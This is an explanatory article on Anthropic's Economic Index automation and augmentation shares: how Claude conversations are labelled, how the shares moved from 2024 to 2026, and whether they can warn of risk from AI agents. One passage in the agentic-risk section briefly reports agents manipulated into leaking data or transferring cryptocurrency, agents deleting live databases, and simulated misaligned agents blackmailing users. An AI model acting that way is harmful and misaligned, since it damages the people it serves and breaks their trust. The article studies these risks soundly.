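# Automation and augmentation shares in AI usage data as an indicator of risk from AI agents

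## What are automation and augmentation shares, and why read them as a warning?

The automation share is the percentage of conversations with an AI system in which a person hands over a whole task, and the augmentation share is the percentage in which the person and the AI work on a task together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published both figures since early 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The figures come from a language model that labels each conversation in a sample of real ones. Anthropic's researchers designed them to study jobs. But people may watch a task less closely when they hand it over, so a rise in the automation share can look like an early sign of harm from AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text.

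A shop owner who needs a letter to a supplier about a late delivery can give Claude the facts, ask for a finished letter, copy the result and close the window. Or she can paste in her own draft, ask where it is weak, turn down one suggestion, request a firmer opening and write the last paragraph herself. The two letters may read much the same, but the first conversation adds to the automation share and the second to the augmentation share.

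The two shares are based on five labels. The labels and the examples in the table come from the first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025).

| Label | Counts towards | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives the AI a complete task, with minimal back-and-forth | Asks for technical documentation in Markdown, a simple text format |
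| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly relays results until the task is done | Pastes in the error from a failing Python script, then the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a piece of work with the AI over several rounds | Drafts a marketing strategy, then asks for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for knowledge or an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
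| Validation | Augmentation | Brings finished work for checking | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

The first published split was 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Anthropic (2026) confirms in the March 2026 edition of the Index that it has kept the same five types since then.

The two shares are harder to separate than the table suggests. In the 2025 paper, a feedback loop relied on results from outside the conversation, as when a script failed and the person passed the error along. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates the same label with someone who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. The second request is a judgement of taste and closely resembles the marketing example used for task iteration a year earlier, so a conversation like this could plausibly be counted in either share.

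Both shares also cover only what happens in the chat. Handa and colleagues could not observe whether people edited a reply, checked it against another source or pasted it straight into a document. The shop owner with the finished letter, for example, may rewrite half of it before she posts it. The researchers noted that the true proportion of augmentation might therefore be higher than their figure, and that automating a simple task can still strengthen a person's work when it is part of a larger project that the person directs.

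### A distinction from labour economics

The terms "automation" and "augmentation" come from economists who study how machines change the demand for workers. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed treating work as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine might perform. Autor argued in 2015 that technologies automate some tasks but often complement people's work on others, making them more capable, which can raise demand for labour. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explored a model in which automation displaces old tasks and can also lead to new ones. On this view, a machine that takes over a task may leave workers worse off or better off, depending on what happens to the rest of their work.

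Handa and colleagues applied the distinction to single conversations, where it fits only loosely because a label describes the form of one exchange, while economists ask who gains or loses work across a market. The difficulty came up at a Harvard forum in September 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it was both, since the model would augment Furman and displace the assistant.

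The first Index paper presented its data as an early signal of economic change. It referred to "leading indicators of economic effects" and to giving policymakers time to respond as AI transforms work, but made no such claim about accidents, misuse or loss of control. Anthropic has largely kept to that purpose. For the June 2026 edition, it linked the usage of about 9,700 survey respondents to their expectations and found that people with a higher automation share were more hopeful about their pay and job security. The case for also reading the automation share as a safety warning has to come from somewhere other than labour economics.

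### Agents, agentic risk and leading indicators

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts a plain language model, which can draft an email or recommend a stock, with an agent, which can send the email and buy the stock. Agentic risk is the risk of harm from what AI systems do when they act through tools over many steps, rather than from what they say. A chatbot's bad advice does no harm unless somebody follows it, whereas an agent with write access to a database can do damage directly.

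Stein sorts the dangers by cause. Criminals can misuse agents, and have already manipulated some into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Agents can also make mistakes. Some in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Agents can be misaligned, meaning they pursue something their developers or users did not intend, and in simulations misaligned agents have blackmailed their users. Large numbers of agents acting at once could strain shared systems, for example by all withdrawing money from banks, though Stein regards this kind of structural harm as mostly theoretical so far. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, relay a concern that harms from autonomous systems are both more important and harder to anticipate, which is one reason to want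 an early signal.

A leading indicator is a measure that reliably moves before the outcome of interest. Building permits are a standard example because they rise before construction does. The outcome must also follow most rises in the measure, seldom occur without one, and come late enough to leave time to act. Stein gives an example from software. An unofficial tool that connects agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built calendar tools into its chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. The unofficial tool was an early sign of wider use, but a warning about agentic risk has to predict harm, which is much harder.

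Risk managers use a related idea, the key risk indicator. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines it as a measurable signal that serves as a proxy for a risk. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer must reach a matching level of protection. In the framework's hypothetical example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a named security standard. The thresholds are based on a risk model, which describes step by step how a change could lead to harm and gives an estimate for each step. A risk model for the automation share needs four steps.

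### The argument in four links

1. People hand over more whole tasks. The automation share bears directly on this link and on no other. A rise in the figure supports it only if the labels are sound, if the classifier (the language model that assigns them) has not itself changed, and if the sampled traffic still covers the same products. A new mix of users could also lift the total while every individual carries on as before. Other companies' data offer a further check.

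2. More of what the AI does goes unreviewed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe the pressure in an extreme case. By August 2026 interactive agents at the company were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so review changed form there and did not simply disappear. This link stands or falls on whether a directive conversation is really an AI acting unattended.

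3. More of that unreviewed action has consequences. The thing to look for is an unattended consequential action: an act by an AI system that changes something outside the conversation and takes effect before any person reviews it. A poem that nobody checks harms no one, while a payment that nobody checks may. The same question about directive conversations tests this link, because a complete handover can end in nothing more than a paragraph of text.

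4. Errors, misuse and misaligned behaviour then do more harm. Here it matters why people delegate. If they hand over more because the systems have earned it, each act may be safer than the last; if they are relying on them too much, the reverse holds. The link also needs a record in which the share rose first and harm followed.

The chain works like a product of factors:

expected harm = *N* × *d* × *u* × *c* × *h*

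*N* is the number of tasks people bring to AI, *d* the fraction they hand over completely, *u* the fraction of those that no person reviews in time, *c* the fraction of the unreviewed tasks that change something outside the conversation, and *h* the average harm from each task that does. The automation share is at best an estimate of *d*. Suppose *d* rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while better monitoring lowers *u* from 0.50 to 0.40. Their product stays at 0.20, so expected harm does not change. If instead *d* stays flat and *N* doubles, expected harm doubles but the share stays the same.

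The factors also depend on one another. People may delegate most freely where little is at stake, in which case *c* falls as *d* rises. Anthropic found some sign that autonomy and risk don't always rise together when it had Claude score nearly a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software, from 1 to 10 on both. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's rough comparative ratings, but they are enough to show that a count of independent actions can rise because agents are doing more low-risk tasks.

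The formula also leaves out harm from work that people do not hand over. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents a taxonomy of risks from workplace agents. In it, the risks of automated deployments fall mainly on institutions, as legal exposure, operational failure and damage to reputation. The risks of augmented deployments fall on individual workers, as eroding skills, displaced professional judgement and stress. A falling automation share therefore does not mean that the risk has gone.

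### Who has proposed delegation as a risk signal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes the most similar argument. It warns less about a rogue agent than about a slow loss of human influence as companies, states and cultures stop depending on people's participation. It suggests tracking this loss through, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Both measures count different things from the automation share. The Index's automation share is the fraction of sampled Claude conversations in which the user hands over a task, so a request for a recipe counts as much as a decision to close a factory. The measure of corporate decisions would cover all major decisions, including those made without AI, so it could rise for years while the automation share stayed flat. The paper lists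 as an open research question how to distinguish beneficial augmentation from a problematic displacement of human influence, which is roughly what a reader of the Index would like to learn from the two shares.

Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the clearest case for usage data as an early signal of agentic risk. He collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and had a language model sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Packages with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a trend he tracked in collaboration with the Bank of England. His indicator covers the third link, how much agents can do. He leaves out autonomy because,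 he argues, it depends on how people configure an agent and not on its tools. He also cautions that downloads record installation, not use, and that his study does not measure risk directly.

Financial authorities also treat AI adoption as something to monitor. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which advises national regulators, has identified direct and proxy indicators for monitoring AI adoption in finance and the related vulnerabilities. The Bank of England watches four areas that could reveal a developing systemic risk, one of which is greater use of AI in the core financial decisions of banks and insurers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* prioritises model capability but also recommends external indicators, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. Anthropic writes that its methods allow it to monitor whether usage moves towards tasks that are both more autonomous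 and more risky. The automation share does not combine autonomy with risk in this way.

Experts treat delegation as a danger in its own right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes a category for loss of human agency, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI. Using a count of delegated conversations to gauge other risks is a further step, and none of these works takes it with the automation share. None defends the strong version of the argument either, in which a rise in the share is by itself advance warning of harm from agents. The four-link chain is reconstructed from claims that different people have made about different measures.

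## How is a conversation labelled?

Anthropic's researchers give the classifier a conversation's transcript and a page of instructions, and the classifier returns one of the five labels or "None". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool that does this at scale. The researchers wanted to study how people use Claude without having staff read private chats, and users send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

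### From a chat to a statistic

Labelling starts with a sample of conversations. For the first published split, Handa and colleagues took one million from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, dating from 16 to 23 December 2024. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced these week-long samples with continuous daily sampling.

The sampling method can affect the result. Tamkin and colleagues describe one method that picks conversations at random, each with the same chance, and another that picks Claude's replies at random and then keeps only one per conversation. The second method favours long conversations, because a chat with twenty replies is roughly twenty times as likely to enter the sample as a chat with one. Directive conversations involve little back-and-forth, so sampling by reply would tend to lower their share.

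Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, then screens each conversation by answering yes or no to whether it possibly involves an occupational task. The shop owner's request for a letter to her supplier would pass easily. Many requests from people who are not at work would also pass, because the conversation only has to possibly involve such a task. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work, though most of these still resembled something people do for a living. For example, someone planning their own meals is doing a task that dietitians do.

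The model then matches the conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The tasks are too many to fit in one prompt, so the researchers had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 individual tasks at the bottom. Claude starts at the top and picks the best branch at each level, so the supplier letter might pass through a broad business group and end at a task about correspondence. If several tasks fit, Claude picks the most relevant one. The researchers also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results.

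A separate prompt produces the collaboration label. The researchers combine this label with the task label, so they can report how often people hand over a particular kind of task as well as tasks in general. Each conversation counts once, however many requests it contains.

Finally, the researchers drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This is mainly to protect privacy, since a very rare task might identify the person who asked for it, but it also removes some statistical noise. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how Clio might leak private information, describes such minimums as one of several protections, along with removing personal details and having a model audit the results. Fewer than a fifth of the O\*NET tasks appear in the first paper's results, partly because people do not bring most of them to a chatbot.

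The minimum matters more for safety than for economics. A study of jobs loses little by ignoring a task that three people tried, but a serious accident with an agent could begin with a request that unusual. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety work, Anthropic removes the minimum and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts. It did this after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was doing so, then used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules. They were looking directly for problems with an early agent and did not rely on the automation share.

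### The instructions behind the label

Handa and colleagues published the full prompt for the collaboration label. The prompt contains a one-line definition of each of the five patterns and an instruction to focus on how the person structures requests and engages with the AI. The model must write two or three sentences of reasoning, with specific examples from the conversation, before answering.

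The words "automation" and "augmentation" do not appear in the prompt. The model chooses among five descriptions of a person's behaviour, and the researchers add up the labels afterwards. Nor does the prompt contain any question about what was at stake, whether Claude used tools or whether anyone checked the work. (Anthropic later added a separate rating, the AI autonomy score, for how much decision-making a conversation leaves to the AI.)

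Each conversation gets one label. The model must choose the pattern most representative of the person's behaviour and, if there are several, the one that appears most often. The prompt does not specify whether to count messages, requests or the amount of text devoted to each pattern, and the label for a long conversation might depend on which is counted.

The researchers also told the model to answer "None" when it was unsure or had too little context, and to use that answer "liberally", because the task would be possible for only some conversations. This precaution is sensible, but it makes short chats hard to label. The model could label a conversation with one request and one reply "None", because it offers very little context, or "directive", because it looks like complete delegation with minimal interaction.

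The published shares of 43% automation and 57% augmentation add up to 100%, so they exclude conversations labelled "None". The number of conversations given that label can change the shares, but the shares don't show it. Suppose a model labels 344 of 1,000 conversations as automation, 456 as augmentation and 200 as "None". The automation share is 344 out of 800, or 43%. If another model labels 50 of those 200 as directive, a type of automation, and leaves the other labels the same, the share rises to 394 out of 850, or 46%, even though the conversations are the same.

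These labels are all based on the text of the conversation. Clio converts each transcript into a standard format, with special handling for material such as images and calls to other software. The transcript doesn't show what happens after the chat ends, so a letter that the shop owner sends without reading gets the same label as one she rewrites by hand. In a feedback loop, information can also be missing from the middle of the conversation, because the result of running the code appears only if the person reports it.

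### Three conversations that could go either way

The shop owner's letter is easy to label, and so is a conversation in which a beginner asks five questions about photosynthesis. The following three invented conversations are harder.

A nurse pastes in a cover letter she has written and asks Claude to check it for mistakes and fix any it finds. Claude returns the corrected letter, and she thanks it and leaves. The best label is probably validation, which the prompt defines as using AI to check or validate one's own work. But a reader could reasonably call the conversation directive, because she left all the corrections to Claude and accepted the result after one exchange.

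A café manager asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula to calculate overtime pay. He tries it and reports an error message, so Claude revises the formula. He then says one employee's total looks too high, and Claude revises the formula again. Finally, he asks to see the hours and minutes as well as the pay. The error message is clearly feedback from the environment, meaning a result from outside the chat, and the last request is clearly a refinement, so the label depends on the second follow-up. If the manager was passing on what the spreadsheet showed, two of his three follow-ups were relayed results and the conversation is a feedback loop. If he noticed the problem because he knows roughly what his staff earn, he was using his own judgement to improve the work, and the better label is task iteration.

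The third conversation is mixed. The treasurer of a small charity asks Claude how tax relief on donations works, then asks two more questions about the rules. Next she pastes in a year of donations and asks Claude to prepare the claim, adding that she will submit it that afternoon. Three of her four messages ask for an explanation, so under the prompt's rule the label is learning. A labeller who went by her purpose would probably choose directive, since the explanations led up to the claim. Learning counts as augmentation, even though she handed Claude the task in which a mistake was most likely to cause trouble.

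In all three disagreements, one label counts as automation and the other as augmentation. Such disagreements may be uncommon, since human raters agreed with about nine labels in ten in one check of 150 conversations. Long conversations may be harder to label. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's summaries, the main failure was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations that covered several topics, though summarising is a different task from choosing a label.

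Anthropic's own reports have also defined a feedback loop more loosely. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes people who "automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed", without mentioning the environment. That description would cover the café manager under either reading. A reader relying on it would expect the automation share to include much work that counts as task iteration under the original prompt.

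### Where do feedback loops belong?

People who agree on the labels can still disagree about how to group them. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used Anthropic's published data and reported that 78.7% of AI interactions were augmentation and 21.3% were automation, counting feedback loops as augmentation. The table shows the paper's figures under each grouping. The share for task iteration and validation is what remains after subtracting the others.

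| Label | Share | Jadhav and Danve's grouping | Anthropic's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 21.3% | Automation | Automation |
| Feedback loop | 32.5% | Augmentation | Automation |
| Learning | 29.9% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Task iteration and validation | 16.3% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| **Total automation** | | **21.3%** | **53.8%** |

Moving one label turns a large majority for augmentation into a small majority for automation. This matters because Jadhav and Danve cite the 78.7% figure when they advise companies to train employees to work with AI instead of replacing them.

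Their description of a feedback loop, in which people "iteratively refine AI outputs", is part of the problem because it is very close to the prompt's definition of task iteration. They also credit Anthropic with finding that augmentation leads automation by roughly four to one, but the split that Handa and colleagues published, 57% to 43%, is about 1.3 to one.

The percentages may also describe tasks rather than interactions. Jadhav and Danve worked from label shares for 3,364 separate tasks and do not mention weighting them by how often people use Claude for each task. The weights are available but easy to miss. In the March 2025 release of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the labels for each task are in one file and each task's share of usage is in others, so calculating a weighted average requires combining them.

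Weighting tasks by how common they are can make a large difference to the overall share of feedback loops. If Claude has 9,000 conversations about debugging software, 60% of them feedback loops, and 1,000 about writing museum labels, 10% of them feedback loops, then feedback loops make up 55% of all the conversations. A plain average of the two tasks gives 35%, because it counts them equally even though debugging is nine times as common.

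The missing weights probably do not explain everything, though. Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of feedback loops involved coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of Claude. A plain average over tasks should therefore make feedback loops look rarer than they are, as in the example. Yet the 32.5% share for feedback loops is about double the share in Anthropic's first sample. Appel and colleagues put directive conversations at 27% of that sample, which leaves about 16% for feedback loops within the 43% automation share. Something else must have raised the number. The 54% in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how people use Claude, though it does illustrate how much the grouping matters.

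There is a reasonable case for each grouping. The case for Anthropic's is that Claude does the thinking. When a programmer pastes in one error message after another, Claude diagnoses each fault and writes each repair, while the programmer mostly copies text between two windows, which software could do. It makes sense to count this as automation if an economist wants to know which parts of a job a machine can perform. *AI at Work*, Poleg's independent dashboard of the Index data, uses the same grouping.

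The case for augmentation is that the programmer runs every version of the code, sees what it does and can stop at any point. The original prompt also describes both feedback loops and task iteration as an "iterative dialogue", and separates them only by the kind of feedback the person gives. It is odd that two such similar labels fall on opposite sides of the most important division in the data, between automation and augmentation. OpenAI and Microsoft sort conversations into different categories of their own, so their work does not settle the question.

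For agentic risk, the argument from presence is stronger. Suppose 15 of every 100 conversations are feedback loops about code, and a new coding tool lets Claude run the code and read the errors itself. People now make one request and wait, so those 15 conversations become directive. Anthropic's automation share does not change, because it already includes both labels. Under the alternative grouping, automation rises by 15 percentage points. The programmers no longer see each result before the next attempt, and someone worried about unsupervised agents would want to notice that change. The directive share rises under either grouping, so it is worth checking separately.

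## What have the shares done since 2024?

On Claude.ai, the automation share rose from 41% in December 2024 to 49% in August 2025, then fell to 45% in November and 44% in February 2026. August is the only sample in which automation exceeded augmentation. The first-party API is Anthropic's own programming interface, through which developers and firms send requests to Claude from software. About three-quarters of those requests counted as automation in 2025, but the share dropped sharply in early 2026.

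The table gives percentages of all sampled conversations, including those that received none of the five labels. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Sample | Surface | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai | 27% | 41% (first published as 43%) | 56% (first published as 57%) | 3% |
| February–March 2025 | Claude.ai | – | Below augmentation | Above automation | – |
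| 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai | 39% | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai | 32% | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | 32–33% (estimate) | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 4–11 August 2025 | First-party API | – | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | First-party API | 64% | About 75% | – | – |
| 5–12 February 2026 | First-party API | – | Sharply lower | Slightly higher | – |

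The first row gives two versions of one result because the original split left out unlabelled conversations. The January 2026 edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) includes them, which gives 41% automation and 56% augmentation. On that basis, automation had risen about three points by February, when it reached 44%. Comparing February's figure with the original 43% gives a rise of only one point. In August 2025, automation made up 51% of labelled conversations but 49% of all conversations, so whether it had a majority also depends on which conversations are counted.

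The February split comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March 2026 edition. The notes give no overall directive share, only 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 38.1% for everyone else. Automation makes up 41.5% of the experienced group's conversations and 49.8% of the newer group's. The five labels add up to 100% in each group, so these figures exclude unlabelled conversations. On the same basis, the published automation share rises from 44% to about 45%, which implies a roughly even mix of the two groups. With that mix, the directive share is about 34% of labelled conversations, or 32% to 33% of all conversations.

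The series of overall splits stops there. Anthropic changed its sampling for the June 2026 edition, and the main text of that edition contains no overall split. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

### The peak in August 2025

The rise in the automation share came entirely from the directive label, which went from 27% to 39% in eight months. Most of the offsetting decline was in task iteration and learning. Feedback loops, the other kind of automation, fell from about 14% in December to about 10% in August (the automation share minus the directive share), so the automation share rose by only eight points.

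Appel and colleagues offered several explanations. Better models may produce good work at the first attempt, leaving people less to correct. People may also have become more confident about handing over whole tasks as they gained experience, which the researchers called a form of learning by doing. The user base might also have changed. The researchers linked some new kinds of request to features Anthropic had launched that spring, such as web search.

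The best evidence for the first explanation was in coding. Requests to create new code rose from 4.1% of conversations to 8.6%, while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Both changes would be expected if Claude's code worked the first time more often, and they fit the decline in feedback loops, most of which had involved coding and debugging. But they can't explain all of the twelve-point rise in the directive share, because even if every additional conversation about new code had been directive, the share would have risen by only 4.5 points.

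New features directly explain even less of the rise. The tasks that Appel and colleagues linked to web search and a research mode grew many times over, but from almost nothing, and together they still made up less than 1% of conversations. The directive share rose across a wide range of occupations, so the cause must have been broader than code or search. Some of the rise also came from a new labelling model, since August's automation share was 45% under the older one.

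### The reversal

Three months later, the directive share had fallen seven percentage points. The shift was again spread across many kinds of work, and Anthropic found that task iteration accounted for most of the growth in augmentation. It suggested that new features may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. These features let Claude create files, remember information between conversations and follow "Skills", which customise how it carries out a workflow.

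In February 2026, the augmentation share on Claude.ai rose by about one more percentage point. Anthropic (2026) traced this to small increases in validation and learning and gave no further explanation. It did note that the sample was unusual in several ways: students in some countries were on holiday, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, and the sample week overlapped with the release of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users.

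The API result for the same week is harder to interpret. Anthropic described the fall in automation as sharp and the rise in augmentation as slight. Every request is either automation, augmentation or unlabelled, so if both descriptions are accurate, many more requests must have gone unlabelled. This could plausibly have happened if more of the sample consisted of fragments of longer tasks. Each API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a session, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits its work into many small requests. A record might contain too little of the task for a labelling model to classify it. In that case, the fall would be weak evidence that firms had started to supervise Claude more closely.

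Two kinds of automated work on the API at least doubled their share of requests over the same three months. One was sales outreach, including drafting cold emails and researching potential customers. The other was trading and market operations, in which Claude monitors positions, proposes investments and informs traders about market conditions. Claude proposes these investments rather than making them, but the work is still closer to consequential action than most of what people ask for in a chat window. Uses like these can grow even while the overall automation share falls.

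### Do the explanations fit together?

Each explanation is reasonable for the period it was meant to cover. They are less convincing as an account of the whole series.

The automation share fell five percentage points between August and February, even though the models improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 three months before it took the February sample, and released Opus 4.6 in the same period as the sample. If better models lead people to delegate more, the share should have risen. Some other factor could have outweighed that effect, but then readers cannot use the share to judge how capable the models have become.

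In September 2025, Anthropic gave learning by doing as a possible reason why people delegated more. In March 2026, it found that people with at least six months' experience delegated less and iterated more, and considered that consistent with learning by doing too. It acknowledged that the result "pushes back against" its earlier hypothesis. The 2025 report already contained grounds to doubt that hypothesis, because Appel and colleagues found that countries with higher use of Claude per person had less automation, after adjusting for the tasks people brought.

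Neither comparison follows the same people over time. Early adopters may have been more collaborative from the start, and those who got little out of Claude may have left before February. So individuals may delegate more as they gain experience, even though the experienced group delegates less than the newcomers. People may also learn which tasks they can safely hand over and which need discussion, which could raise or lower the share.

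The account based on features is weak in a different way, because it could explain almost any result. Once Claude can create files, the shop owner writing to her supplier might download a finished letter and leave, and the conversation would be directive. Or she might open the letter, find the second paragraph too long and ask for a change, and the conversation would probably be task iteration. Nobody could have predicted from the list of features alone which kind of conversation would become more common. Comparing people who had the new features with similar people who did not would be a much better test.

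An influx of new users doesn't easily explain the February figures either. New users were more directive than experienced users, so an influx should have raised the directive share, which barely moved.

### Extending the August trend

The automation share rose eight points in the 231 days between the first sample and the August 2025 one, or just over one point a month, and the directive share rose twelve. In September 2025 a reader could have forecast later shares by assuming that each would keep rising at its earlier rate. The next table compares that forecast with a simpler one, in which the shares stay at their August level.

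| Measure and sample | Straight line | No change after August | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, November 2025 | 52.5% | 49% | 45% |
| Automation, February 2026 | 55.4% | 49% | 44% |
| Directive, November 2025 | 44.2% | 39% | 32% |
| Directive, February 2026 | 48.6% | 39% | 32–33% |

The straight-line projection was off by more than seven points in November and more than eleven in February. It did worse than assuming no change, and it did worst on the directive share, which had looked like the clearest trend. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit could not show whether the projection was reliable.

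If a safety team had set an alarm for when automation overtook augmentation, the alarm would have gone off on 15 September 2025, when Anthropic published the August figures. It would have stayed on until 15 January 2026, when the November figures came out, even though augmentation's share had by then been the larger one again for about two months.

Anthropic concluded in January that the August spike had "overstated" the speed of a real upward trend. In November, the automation share was still four points above its level in the first sample. By February it was three points above, a rise over nearly fourteen months at about a fifth of the pace that the August figures implied. The directive share supports Anthropic's conclusion somewhat better, since it was still five or six points above where it started.

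Either way, the claim depends heavily on the earliest data, since a series starting in August 2025 shows two falls in a row. The labelling models also changed over the period. Coverdale's *aieconindex* (2026), a software package for working with the Index data, comes with a warning that comparisons between releases depend on the model version.

### How much can five weeks support?

Each of the main samples contains about a million conversations, so sampling error is very small. With an automation share of 45%, the usual margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person can contribute several conversations. The four-point fall between August and November is far too large for sampling error to explain.

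But a trend also has to hold in the weeks between samples, and the published splits cover only five weeks out of about sixty. A sample of a million conversations can measure a week very precisely even if that week is unusual. Five widely spaced samples cannot show how much the share normally moves from one week to the next. If it typically varied by half a point either side of its average, a four-point fall would be strong evidence of a real change. If it typically varied by two points, two ordinary weeks would differ by four points or more about one time in six.

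There is good evidence that the day of the week and the time of year affect what people ask for. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Week-long samples average out the differences between weekdays and weekends but not those between seasons, and the first sample comes from the week before Christmas.

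The effect of the seasons on the automation share is less clear. In the February sample, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, with the steepest drop in countries where most students were on holiday, but learning conversations became slightly more common. The sample therefore gives little support to the idea that automation rises in August because students in much of the world are on holiday and have fewer learning conversations.

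Anthropic's continuous sampling could show how much the share normally varies from week to week. Until Anthropic publishes a split from that sampling, the existing series suggests a modest rise in directive conversations on Claude.ai since late 2024 but gives little idea of how fast it happened.

The difference between the API and Claude.ai is much better supported. In November 2025, 64% of API requests were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations. Both samples came from the same week, so change over time cannot explain the gap. Some of the gap probably arises because the API data consist of single requests and replies, which leave no room for back-and-forth. Even so, the 32-point gap is far larger than the 12-point range of directive shares reported for Claude.ai between December 2024 and February 2026.

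## Do other companies' data show the same thing?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and OpenRouter have all studied how people use AI, but none publishes an automation share that can be compared with Anthropic's. Their data show that people gave much more work to agents in the first half of 2026, but show no common trend in chat products. The ChatGPT and Claude measures seem to have moved in opposite directions over the months that both cover.

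### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues, sorts messages to OpenAI's chatbot into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". A model labels a person's latest message, using earlier ones as context. OpenAI's published prompt for the model defines asking as seeking information or advice and doing as requesting that ChatGPT perform a task. A message counts as doing if it requests output "created primarily by the model", and the prompt's examples include a request to make an email more formal. Expressing covers messages that do neither.

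OpenAI's first public release of these data used 100,000 messages a month from adults with individual accounts, starting in July 2024. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, so it probably understates business use.

News reports on the 2025 study give two splits between asking and doing. Sherwood News, in *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, reported 49% asking and 40% doing. Campaign Asia, in *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, reported 52% and 35%. The second split probably describes a later part of the sample, because the researchers found that asking had grown faster than doing over the previous year.

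Some of that change may reflect a drop in the share of ChatGPT use that was for work, which fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to Gizmodo. Work messages are much more likely than others to request a task, or "doing". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 56% of work messages were doing. If that share and a 27% share for all other messages had both stayed constant, the drop in work use alone would have lowered the overall doing share from 41% to 35% over the year.

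The main evidence in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as they are outside it. This doesn't establish the opposite trend that the title suggests, because the gap could stay the same while the overall share of "doing" rose or fell.

### Why "doing" is not "directive"

OpenAI labels each message by what the person wants, whereas Anthropic labels a whole conversation by how the person works with the AI to get it. If the shop owner asks ChatGPT for a finished letter to her supplier, then sends two more messages asking for a firmer opening and a shorter ending, OpenAI's scheme labels all three messages "doing". Anthropic's scheme would label the same conversation "task iteration", which counts as augmentation. If she had stopped after the first request, it would be "directive", which counts as automation.

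The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose people have 100 conversations with a chatbot. In 50 they ask one factual question, and in the other 50 they ask for a letter and then for three changes. Of the 250 messages, 200 (80%) count as doing, and the automation share is zero. Then the model improves and everyone accepts the first letter. Now only 50 of 100 messages count as doing, so the doing share falls to 50%, while the automation share rises to 50%. People are delegating more, but the doing share has fallen because they no longer ask for changes.

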